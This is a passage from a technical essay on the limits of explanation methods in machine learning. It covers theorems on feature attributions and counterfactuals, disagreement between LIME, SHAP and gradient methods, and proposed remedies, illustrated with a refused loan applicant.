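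Their "no free lunch" theorem matters when the model f lies outside G, as when a straight line is used to explain a curve. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any member of G can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits the model in its own neighbourhood, another neighbourhood of the same case contains an input where its loss is at least d(f, G). The proof takes the input where the explanation fits worst and uses the straight line from the case to that input as the new neighbourhood. The loss at that input is the explanation's worst over all inputs, so by definition it is at least d(f, G).

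For example, suppose the model is x² on inputs from 0 to 3, the input being explained is x = 1, and loss is the absolute gap between the model and a line approximating it. The gradient at 1 gives the tangent 2x − 1. The line with the smallest worst-case gap over the whole range is 3x − 1.125.

| | Gap at 1 | Gap at 1.1 | Gap at 3 | Largest gap from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent, 2x − 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 4 | 4 |
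| Best line overall, 3x − 1.125 | 0.875 | 0.965 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

The tangent is excellent for someone considering a move from 1 to 1.1 and poor for someone considering a move to 3. The other line has a smaller error at 3, but it is badly wrong at 1, the case being explained.

The theorem guarantees only that one bad input exists. That input may be unlike any real applicant, and the explanation's average error in the new neighbourhood could still be small. The theorem is also trivial when the model belongs to G, because d(f, G) is then zero. The lender's formula for the refused applicant is linear, so the theorem does not explain why the gradient and SHAP ranked her features differently.

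Han and colleagues explain that kind of disagreement separately. On a linear model with continuous features, the gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights. Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, because they fit a line to the scaling factors or on-off switches instead of to the features. If switching a feature off sets it to zero, these three methods give the refused applicant scores of 0.30 for income, 0.10 for savings and 0.06 for credit history. Credit history drops from second place to last, even though the model has no curvature.

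They advise preferring methods that exactly recover a model simple enough to be its own explanation. This favours gradient-like methods for continuous features and, for yes-or-no features, LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion (which switches off one feature at a time). On-off comparisons can mislead when features are continuous. For example, sin(x) is zero at both x = 0 and x = π, so a method that compares only those two points finds that x has no effect. But choosing to recover the model also means choosing which question to answer, because the model's weights are the same for every applicant.

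In 2022, Han and colleagues also tested how the neighbourhood affects benchmarks. One of their experiments used a small neural network trained on World Health Organization data to predict countries' life expectancy. For 100 cases, they used each method to pick the least important features, then disturbed them. If a method has picked well, the prediction should stay almost unchanged. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best when the researchers replaced the features with zero, while SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when they added Gaussian noise. People who choose an explainer by its benchmark score are therefore also choosing a neighbourhood, perhaps without noticing.

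### Nine requirements for counterfactuals

This theorem does not cover counterfactual searches, because they do not fit a simple function to the model. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, study them by listing properties, or axioms, that one might want. They consider models with finitely many features, each with finitely many values. An explainer takes a model and a case and returns a set of explanations, each a set of feature values.

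| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the case has |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values that every case with this decision has |
| Sceptical Validity | Replacing exactly these values in the case, whatever the new ones are, changes the decision |
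| Novelty | An explanation contains only values that the case lacks |
| Strong Validity | No input with these values gets the original decision |
| Weak Validity | Putting these values into the case changes the decision |

Amgoud and Cooper proved that no explainer can satisfy any of seven combinations of these axioms. One combination is Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty. Success requires at least one explanation, and Non-Triviality requires it to contain at least one value. Feasibility requires the case being explained to have that value, while Novelty requires the case to lack it, so no explainer can satisfy all four.

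Their running example is a model that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

For a friend who likes climbing on a hot day, "if it were not hot, the decision would be different" satisfies Feasibility, and "if it were mild, the decision would be different" satisfies Novelty. Both counterfactuals are true, but the first gives the value to move away from and the second gives a value to move to, so this impossibility is mostly a matter of wording.

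Other combinations fail for more substantial reasons. Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity together require every case to have some part whose replacement is certain to change the decision. For example, the model picks the cinema for a freezing day and a friend who likes reading. It still picks the cinema if only the temperature changes, to mild, if only the activity changes, to climbing, or if both change, to mild and skiing. No part of this case is certain to change the decision when replaced, so no explainer can satisfy all three properties.

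Mild weather with climbing and freezing weather with skiing both lead to the mountain but have no value in common. An explanation made up of values from one case therefore cannot also explain the other, as Equivalence would require, so no explainer can satisfy Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility together.

A loan can illustrate the clash between Success, Novelty and Strong Validity. Suppose a lender approves only people with both a steady job and a clean credit history, and an applicant has the job but not the history. A clean history does not guarantee approval for everyone, since some people with one have no job. Only the pair guarantees it, and Novelty excludes the pair because she already has the job. "A clean history" would probably satisfy her because it is enough in her case, so Strong Validity requires more than she needs here.

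All remaining combinations are possible, except those ruled out because some axioms imply others. Amgoud and Cooper derive five types of counterfactual from the axioms. The table shows the explanations each type gives for the freezing day and the friend who likes reading, omitting any that contain a shorter one.

| Type | What the values must do | Explanations of "cinema" |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Any input that lacks one of them gets a different decision | none |
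| Local necessary | Replacing them all in this case always changes the decision | none |
| Global sufficient | Every input that has them gets a different decision | hot; mild and climbing; freezing and skiing |
| Sceptical sufficient | The same, and the case has none of them | hot; mild and climbing |
| Credulous sufficient | The case has none of them, and putting them into it changes the decision | hot; skiing; mild and climbing |

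"Sufficient" here means enough to change the decision, whereas Mothilal and colleagues use it to mean enough to keep the decision the same. Skiing counts only as a credulous reason because it changes the decision from the cinema to the mountain on a freezing day, but not on a mild day.

Amgoud and Cooper say that nearly all existing counterfactual explainers, including Wachter's and DiCE, return credulous reasons. Such reasons always exist if every feature may change, though finding one can be slow for an arbitrary model. They carry no guarantee if something else about the case also changes. Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. But necessary reasons often do not exist, even for a model with only nine inputs, which limits this advantage.

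The theorems show that no explainer can satisfy certain combinations of axioms for every model and every case. An explainer can still satisfy some of these combinations in particular cases. For instance, every beach case is hot, so "hot" satisfies Coreness and is not empty. The axioms don't cover how large or realistic a change is, or whether a person could make it. Amgoud and Cooper treat these as criteria for choosing among counterfactuals of one type, and note that allowing only changes a person can make may violate Success.

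*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) shows similar conflicts among ten axioms for explainers that give reasons for a model's decision and check them only against a sample of data. It identifies five sets of these axioms that no such explainer can satisfy in full.

### Rankings after retraining

Because training usually involves some randomness, a lender who retrains the same kind of model on the same records can get one that is just as accurate but relies on different features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that this limits any ranking of features by importance.

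Caraker and colleagues call a ranking faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the higher importance score in that model. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. A complete ranking puts one of every two features above the other, which is unrelated to the completeness property of Integrated Gradients. They prove that no ranking can have all three properties if two of these models disagree about the order of two features. Suppose income scores higher than debt-to-income ratio in one model and lower in the other. A complete ranking must put one of them first, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to one model. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

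The paper's example is the letter that a lender in the United States must send to a refused applicant. Depending on the training run, the letter could cite low income or high debt relative to income. The importance scores in the paper are global, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP values, whereas the letter must give reasons for one person. But the proof works equally well with a single applicant's scores if two models disagree about her.

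Caraker and colleagues show that if two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the data-generating process unchanged, then any model that relies more on one has an equally accurate counterpart that relies more on the other. The paper's title and abstract emphasise correlated features, but correlation alone does not force models to disagree in this way. Income and debt-to-income ratio, for example, are correlated but hardly interchangeable.

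In their simulations, when two features had equal effects on the outcome, about half of all pairs of models ranked them in opposite orders, whatever the correlation between the features. At a correlation of 0.7, a difference of 0.2 between effects of about 1 eliminated the reversals. At 0.99, the reversal rate was still 48 percent with a difference of 1. For a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, the paper gives 48 percent in one table and zero in another, so the threshold at that correlation is unclear. Outside simulations, Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

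Switching to the version of SHAP that averages over people who share the applicant's known values does not necessarily solve the problem. Caraker and colleagues prove that the theorem also covers this version if the two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal structure.

They recommend training about 25 models, averaging the scores, and reporting a tie when the difference between two features is not statistically clear. Reporting ties gives up completeness, but it is necessary because averaging alone cannot stabilise the order of two interchangeable features. Their averages will be close but almost never equal, and a new set of 25 models is as likely to reverse the order as to repeat it. A letter based on this method could say that income and debt-to-income ratio were jointly the main reasons.

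The averaged ranking describes what models of this kind tend to learn, but the applicant's rejection came from one particular model. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest debugging a deployed model with its own SHAP values, reported with a warning that the values are unstable. They also claim that every method must either follow a single model and be unstable or average over models and report ties. This claim covers only methods that produce one definite ranking. A lender could instead report that income came first in 55 percent of the retrained models.

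### What an explanation reveals about the model

An explainer could satisfy many axioms and still give its user very little information. For example, a report that only repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how far an explanation narrows down the set of models that could have produced it.

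Start with a class of models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. Once she knows her own score, only the models that give her this score remain. The explanation then removes those that would have received a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call it non-trivial if it removes at least one model, and informative if the remaining set is less complex than before. They measure complexity by how well a class can fit random labels:

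complexity = average of the largest possible (1/n) × Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ)

The xᵢ are n random inputs, the σᵢ are labels of +1 or −1 decided by coin flips, and the maximum is over all models g in the class. For models with outputs between −1 and 1, the complexity ranges from 0 for a single fixed model to 1 for a class that can match any labels.

The results depend heavily on what the user already knows.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
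|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP scores | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual without a guarantee | any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | | any of the above |

The proof for gradients starts with the function that best fits the random labels and changes it in a tiny region around the case so that it has the required slope there. A small enough region contains none of the random inputs, so the changed function fits the labels as well as the original. Knowing the gradient therefore does not reduce the complexity of the class.

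SHAP can also be uninformative, even though it uses the model's behaviour across much of the input space. The SHAP scores for a case depend only on the model's average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with the case. A tree of unlimited depth can put each random input in its own tiny region, away from those shared values, and use the rest of the space to produce the required scores. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is uninformative even for models that add up one function per feature, if those functions can be deep trees. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to such models exactly, so a method can explain one case correctly without providing general information about the model.

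A counterfactual reveals more about a model when it is guaranteed to be the nearest one. The refused applicant might learn that an income of 0.88 would be enough. If she can assume nothing about the model, she cannot tell from this whether 0.87 or 0.95 would also be enough. If the lender instead gives her an approved profile about 0.227 away from hers in straight-line distance, and guarantees that it is the nearest, she also knows that the lender would refuse every closer profile. Most counterfactual searches on complex models stop at a nearby approved profile and cannot guarantee that it is the nearest.

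Günther and colleagues conclude that, without assurances about the model or the explanation, current local explanations are "meaningless". This is too strong for someone with a narrow question. An applicant who learns that an income of 0.88 would get her approved can use that fact, provided that she reaches exactly that income and nothing else changes. The definition excludes such facts by design, because a single input has no effect on how well a class fits random labels. Günther and colleagues reply that explanations should reflect relationships between cases. This is a reasonable demand from an auditor, who has to judge the whole model, but less so from an applicant who wants to know about one alternative.

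### One best explainer, or two

The theorems rule out an explainer that is best for every purpose, but one may still be best for a particular purpose. Han and colleagues point out that once the neighbourhood is fixed, the best explanation is the one that minimises the chosen loss there. This follows almost directly from their definition, and the best line may still fit poorly, as the gap of 0.875 in the x² example shows. Even so, a lender that knows which changes its applicants care about has a sound basis for choosing a method, although the theorem does not determine who should make that choice.

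Adding a second explainer has a different effect on each result. It helps with linear approximations. Two well-chosen lines, one for inputs from 0 to 1.5 and the other for 1.5 to 3, reduce the largest gap between x² and its approximation from 1.125 to about 0.28. The theorem still applies, but the minimum error is smaller. The user also has to know where each line holds. Someone who receives one slope from the gradient and another from LIME, without knowing which neighbourhood each covers, cannot tell which to use for the change she has in mind.

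In practice, a second explainer fully resolves the clash between Feasibility and Novelty. One explainer can return "hot" as the value to move away from and the other "mild" as a value to move to, as long as each is clearly labelled. The combined output breaks both axioms, since each axiom applies to every explanation returned, but no user needs every explanation to name both values. A second explainer cannot help the friend who likes reading on a freezing day and wants a necessary reason, because none exists. At best, it can offer a different type of explanation, such as "if it were hot".

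Using LIME and SHAP together does not resolve the conflict between faithfulness and stability, because retraining affects both and the proof covers any importance score. The theorem does not apply directly to a counterfactual, which is not a ranking, but the same reasoning does. If one model approves the applicant at an income of 0.88 and a retrained model does not, no fixed statement about whether 0.88 is enough for approval can be right for both. Training more models would show how often this happens, which adding explainers for the same model cannot do.

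Günther and colleagues say that a set of uninformative explanations remains uninformative no matter how many it contains, but this does not follow from their definition alone. Suppose the model could be any function on a bounded range of inputs, with outputs between −1 and 1. One explainer reports whether it is a polynomial, and another whether it is piecewise constant. A "yes" from either is uninformative, because polynomials and step functions can both fit random labels as closely as one likes. But only a constant function is both, so two yeses and the model's output on any one input identify the model completely.

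The claim does hold, however, for feature attributions combined with ordinary counterfactuals. A differentiable function can have the required slope at the applicant's profile and the required decision at the counterfactual, and still fit the random labels everywhere else. The argument for SHAP and deep trees extends in a similar way. Rearranging the tree's outputs on inputs that share no feature value with the applicant, while keeping the average output the same, changes neither her SHAP scores nor the decision on any counterfactual that leaves at least one of her features alone. An applicant who knows nothing else about the model therefore cannot generalise from the two explanations together any more than from one. She would learn more from a guarantee that covers many inputs, such as that a higher income never lowers the score. This would extend her counterfactual from an income of 0.88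 to every income above it.

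## When explanation methods disagree

The theorems show that explanation methods must sometimes conflict, but not how often they do in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and financial companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84 percent) had often seen the results conflict. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem.

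The interviewees were recruited through the companies' explainable machine learning groups, so the 84 percent figure applies to people who routinely compare explainers. In a second group, 14 of 19 people (74 percent) had seen explainers disagree at work, and three of the other five said they had not paid attention to the issue.

### Measuring disagreement

Almost all the interviewees thought it pointless to compare raw scores, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different kinds of number. Instead, they compared the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these comparisons, four of which consider only the k features with the largest scores in absolute value.

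In the example of the refused loan applicant, the gradient was 0.5 for income, 0.3 for credit history and 0.2 for savings. SHAP, with the average applicant as its baseline, gave −0.05, −0.18 and 0. The table compares the two explanations, with k set to 2.

| Measure | What it computes | Gradient against SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 1 |
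| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that match in both position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all feature pairs that both lists put in the same order | 0.67 |

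Income and credit history each move by one place, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 2/(3 × 8) = 0.5.

The zero for sign agreement is misleading. The gradient for income is positive because a higher income would raise her score, while her SHAP value for income is negative because her income is below average. Both statements are true, but the measure counts them as a contradiction.

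### Results from 2022

Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value. They used two tabular datasets, German Credit and COMPAS. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, along with the risk category a scoring tool assigned them. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network on each dataset. They also explained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and a network that sorts news sentences by topic.

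For the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. Han and colleagues' analysis of linear models predicts this split.

Feature agreement on COMPAS was somewhat higher than most of the other measures, partly because it compared the top five features (k = 5) out of only seven. Two random top-five lists would share 71 percent of their features on average.

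Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features, and stronger still on text, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same ready-made image segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had one of 0.001.

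### How practitioners chose

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network to 25 other people, about half of them academics, and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7 percent of the time and gradient × input 7.0 percent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. The belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data accounted for a further 23 percent.

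Choosing by intuition is risky because a surprising explanation may be the one that exposes a fault in the model. Few participants had a better procedure. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements at work, seven used personal rules such as picking a favourite algorithm, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model. The paper's often-repeated figure of 86 percent for ad hoc or absent solutions therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

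### Different methods on one model

This study held each model fixed and took enough samples for the scores to settle, so its results mostly reflect differences between methods. Such differences also appear in newer work. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, a 2026 pilot study, compared LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients to draw a heat map over an image. It measured overlap as the area that two methods both highlight, divided by the area that either highlights. The average overlap was 0.58 and the average rank correlation was 0.52. In one image, Grad-CAM highlighted a staining artefact, LIME highlighted the body of the parasite, and SHAP spread its scores widely.

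Grad-CAM's heat maps matched the annotated parasites best, with an overlap of 0.79 for one species and 0.73 for the other. This is weak evidence that the heat maps are faithful, because the annotations mark where the parasite is, and the network may have used something else.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines why SHAP and LIME diverge, using models that receive a person's age in bands instead of exact years. SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, so when banding changes the output, some scores must change too. LIME's coefficients are slopes, and the intercept of its fitted line can absorb the change in output, so the coefficients need not change. The change in age's SHAP score correlated with the change in output at 0.42 to 0.76, compared with only about 0.10 for LIME. LIME's scores also varied 2.5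 to 4.6 times as much from sampling alone, which may have hidden real changes.

Methods also differ in whether they credit a feature with all or only part of its interactions with other features, and in whether they account for correlations between features. *GRANITE* (2026) focuses on these two choices and proposes a way to find regions of the data where the methods agree.

### Equally accurate models under one method

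Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, varied the model instead. Four tree-based models and a logistic regression were trained on each of 24 datasets, and SHAP values were computed for test cases on which all five made the same prediction. In 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons between two models, the rank correlation between their SHAP values was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

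For COMPAS defendants whom both models rated high risk, the main factor was prior convictions in XGBoost, a popular tree-based model, and age in logistic regression. On Adult-Income, sex was regularly among the top three features for logistic regression but not for XGBoost. An auditor's first impression here depends on which model the developer deployed, rather than on the explainer as in the hospital triage case. Both explanations may be right about their own model.

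Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions between features, which trees can represent but linear models cannot, and argues that more data will not remove it. Nonlinear effects of single features could also cause the gap, since trees can fit those too.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Logistic regression was slightly less accurate than the other models, at 79.2 percent against about 82 percent. The study also used KernelSHAP for logistic regression and TreeSHAP, an algorithm specific to trees, for the tree models, so the method was not quite constant. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for all the models on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear approximations, but the switch to a single explainer could also have contributed.

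In a further experiment with fixed training data, two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana concludes that training randomness explains none of the gap. But XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings, which the main study used, so the two runs probably produced the same model. Neural networks, whose training is random, had an average correlation of 0.552 with one another, barely above the 0.509 to 0.525 between different kinds of model. This fits the theorem on retraining by Caraker and colleagues.

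Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations between several models for each case and treating a low average as a warning sign. When four models had an average above 0.7, a fifth agreed with them 89.2 percent of the time, compared with 34.1 percent when the average was below 0.5. If the average is low, another model might have given the refused applicant different reasons, but the reasons from the model that refused her are not necessarily wrong.

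### Repeated runs of one method

An explanation can change even when the model and method stay the same. SHAP usually fills in absent features from a random sample of background cases, so a new sample gives new scores. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times per case, with 100 background cases each time, and compared every pair of runs. For one type of neural network, the top three features changed by more than a reference threshold in 24 to 49 percent of comparisons, depending on the dataset.

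The worst results came from Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, where the leading feature differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons. On German Credit, the leading feature kept first place in about 96 percent of runs, but two runs for one applicant refused with high confidence produced top-three lists with no feature in common.

The scores themselves hardly changed, and almost no pair of runs exceeded the threshold for straight-line distance. When several features have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reorder them, and a letter that lists the main reasons for a refusal shows only the order. Confident predictions were usually more stable than uncertain ones, but on Give Me Some Credit the reverse was true for several kinds of model.

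### Averaging the explanations

One response to conflicting explanations is to merge them. AGREE, which Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, developed, does so in four steps:

1. Convert each explainer's scores to ranks, because the raw scores have different scales.
2. For each pair of explainers, find the cases whose rankings are most similar to this one's under the first explainer, and check whether they are also similar under the second.
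3. Give each explainer a confidence weight equal to its average alignment with the others.
4. Average the ranks using these weights.

Suppose LIME and SHAP have an alignment of 0.9 with each other and 0.3 with Integrated Gradients. LIME and SHAP each get a weight of 0.6 and Integrated Gradients gets 0.3, so it counts half as much. The procedure never checks which explainer is closest to the model. Adding a second version of SHAP would raise the first version's weight without providing new evidence.

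Pirie and colleagues tested the merged explanations on eight datasets by using them to weight the features in a nearest-neighbour predictor, which classifies a case by looking at similar ones. For local explanations, AGREE matched or beat a plain average of the ranks on seven datasets. For global explanations, it brought no significant improvement. The test measures how well the weights help to predict the outcome, which differs from faithfulness because a model may rely on a feature that is useless for prediction.

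*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* goes further by weighting explainers by several quality measures, including faithfulness and stability. The weights then depend partly on the model, although the user still has to decide how much each measure counts.

### Training a model so that explainers agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead of the explanations. At each training step, their method explains the current network's predictions with both the gradient and Integrated Gradients, and penalises the network when the two differ. In effect, training minimises

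(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

The disagreement term falls as two correlations rise, one between the raw scores and one between the ranks. Both are necessary because a few nearly equal scores can have very different ranks, and scores can differ greatly even when their ranks are identical. Raising λ increases agreement but lowers accuracy.

With λ at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients on a housing dataset rose from 87 to 96 percent. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in training, rose from 56 to 79 percent. On another dataset, Electricity, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets in the study.

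Explainers could also agree because they had all become uninformative. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features with no predictive value to the data. On the Electricity dataset, these features reached LIME's top five in 11.8 percent of cases after normal training and 9.1 percent after consensus training, so by this measure the explanations had not become less informative.

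Consensus training also made the networks closer to linear, which makes sense because the gradient equals the average slope used by Integrated Gradients when the slope never changes. But when the researchers made networks more linear by penalising large weights instead, agreement hardly improved. Linearity may not be enough, since the gradient and SHAP disagree even about the lender's linear formula.

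The datasets had only six or seven features, and the study did not test whether people make better judgements with the new models. Consensus training also cannot explain a decision an existing model has made, because it produces a different model. *EXAGREE* has the same limit because it selects, from models of similar accuracy, the one whose explanations best combine faithfulness with plausibility to stakeholders. A company could also use this kind of selection to choose a model for its convenient explanations.

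### Whether disagreement is an error

Averaging and consensus training both aim to reduce disagreement, whereas *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents software that displays it. The software shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME scores for a random forest side by side, and counts how often the forest's decision rules use each range of values. On the German Credit dataset, all three attribution methods agreed about the feature "other installment plans", but the rule counts indicated the opposite. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues treat such conflicts as a reason to investigate, and stress that agreement would not prove the model correct or fair.

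However, the display cannot identify the cause of a conflict. A rule counts even if it affects very few people, so rule counts and attributions may differ for good reason. On the same dataset, TreeSHAP gave several older age groups negative scores, while KernelSHAP gave them scores close to zero. Both methods are meant to compute Shapley values, so the difference could come from sampling error or from how they fill in absent features, and may reveal little about the forest. Three experts tried the software on weather data. All thought it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction.

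In the position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) respond to the view that disagreement is informative. They trained three networks to diagnose chest X-rays and tested whether each network's heat maps kept highlighting the same areas during the later part of training. They used 2,430 images that every network classified correctly before and after that period. The table gives the average overlap between the earlier and later maps for two heat-map methods.

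| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the explanation method or testing several.

They partly accept that attribution methods measure different things, and argue that this makes testing several methods essential. But they object that a hospital has to decide whether to use a network, and calling the methods complementary does not help it decide when one suggests that the network is stable and another suggests that it isn't. They also criticise AGREE and consensus training for assuming that consensus is always desirable and achievable, since a combined score would not settle the hospital's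 decision either. They recommend choosing a network whose stability hardly depends on the attribution method, in this case DenseNet201.

Their objection is fair, but the recommendation does not follow from the experiment, which compared each method's earlier maps with its own later ones and never compared LayerCAM's maps with Grad-CAM++'s. The two methods could highlight different parts of the lung in DenseNet201 and still be almost equally stable. It is also unclear whether stability is desirable here, because the networks improved between the two measurements. If an improved network relies on different evidence, a faithful heat map should change. The hospital would do better to decide first what it needs to know, such as whether the network uses the diseased area, and then choose a method that measures it.

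### When averaging makes sense

Both sides of this dispute are right about some disagreements, depending on whether the explanations estimate the same quantity. Averaging reduces error from sampling noise, but when explanations estimate different quantities, the difference between them is not an error and averaging only hides it.

Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol that helps apply this test. A researcher first checks that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into features in the same way. The researcher then compares their baselines and how they treat absent features, and runs each method with more samples to measure its approximation error. A researcher should report a substantive disagreement only if all of this matches. Even then, neither method is necessarily wrong, as the min(x₁, x₂) example showed for Integrated Gradients and the Shapley calculation.

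Repeated SHAP runs with random samples from the same background population pass the test. Because Shapley values are averages over background cases, averaging five runs of 100 cases each gives the same result as one run with all 500, apart from any error in sampling the subsets of features. This reduces the random error to about 45 percent of that in a single 100-case run.

Using a few cluster centres instead of a random sample makes SHAP much more consistent from run to run, but it fails the test. In experiments by Hwang and colleagues on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from those based on the full background by more than the threshold in 78 to 90 percent of comparisons. More runs would not remove this difference, because changing the background changes the quantity that SHAP estimates.

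The gradient and SHAP fail it too. For the refused applicant, averaging their rankings would produce a tie between income and credit history. The tie would hide that income has the larger weight in the lender's formula and that credit history accounts for more of her shortfall. She would learn more from seeing the two rankings separately, each with a label.

When explanation methods measure different quantities, testing the model on an altered input can be more useful than averaging the explanations. A merged heat map for the malaria image would cover part of the staining artefact and part of the parasite. A researcher who suspects that the network relied on the artefact can remove it from the image and see whether the network still detects malaria.

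## Feature scores as advice to a refused applicant

The refused applicant would be mistaken to treat the main reasons for her refusal as a list of things to change, though applicants may well read them that way. Her SHAP scores against the average applicant were −0.18 for credit history, −0.05 for income and 0 for savings. Credit history counted most against her, but only time can lengthen it. Savings scored 0, yet raising them could help her. If she raised her savings to 1.0 and her income from 0.60 to 0.68, she would reach 0.60 and get the loan. Without the extra savings, her income would have to reach 0.88.

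The scores are correct. But her savings are average, so they would score zero whatever weight the lender gave them, and she cannot tell from the score whether saving more would help.

### The same score with opposite advice

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem extends well beyond a few misleading zeros. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference in output between the case and the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up one function per feature, it gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

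A single feature is enough to see the difficulty. Take a baseline of 0, a person at 1, and two possible models.

| Input | Model A: x | Model B: 3x − 2x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 1 (the person) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.88 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes its score at f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models. But the slope at 1 is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. If approval requires an output of 1.05, the person should raise the feature under model A and lower it under model B, and they can't work out which from the score. Scores can also differ when the right advice is the same. If model A's output at the baseline were −4 instead of 0, and the model were unchanged near the person, the score would be 5, but the person should still raise the feature.

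Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any feature score and any model behaviour near the applicant's case, there is a model that has both. Linearity extends this result to many features, because the proof can use models that depend on only one of them.

The result is stated as a hypothesis test. The user sees the scores and has to decide between two claims, for example that raising a feature raises the output and that raising it lowers the output. The test's specificity is its worst chance of being right among models for which the first claim is true, and its sensitivity is its worst chance among models for which the second is true. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each. The theorem is that no way of reading the scores can make the two add up to more than 1. In the table, a user who answers "raise it" with probability p on seeing a score of 1 is right with probability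 p under model A and 1 − p under model B.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, and that the possible models include piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do. It does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient is +1 for model A and −1 for model B, and is reliable for small enough changes.

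Linear models are also exempt, and Bilodeau and colleagues write that every method recovers their behaviour exactly. With a linear model, the applicant could divide each feature's SHAP score by her distance from that feature's average to get its weight. This doesn't work for her savings, which are exactly average, because she would be dividing by zero.

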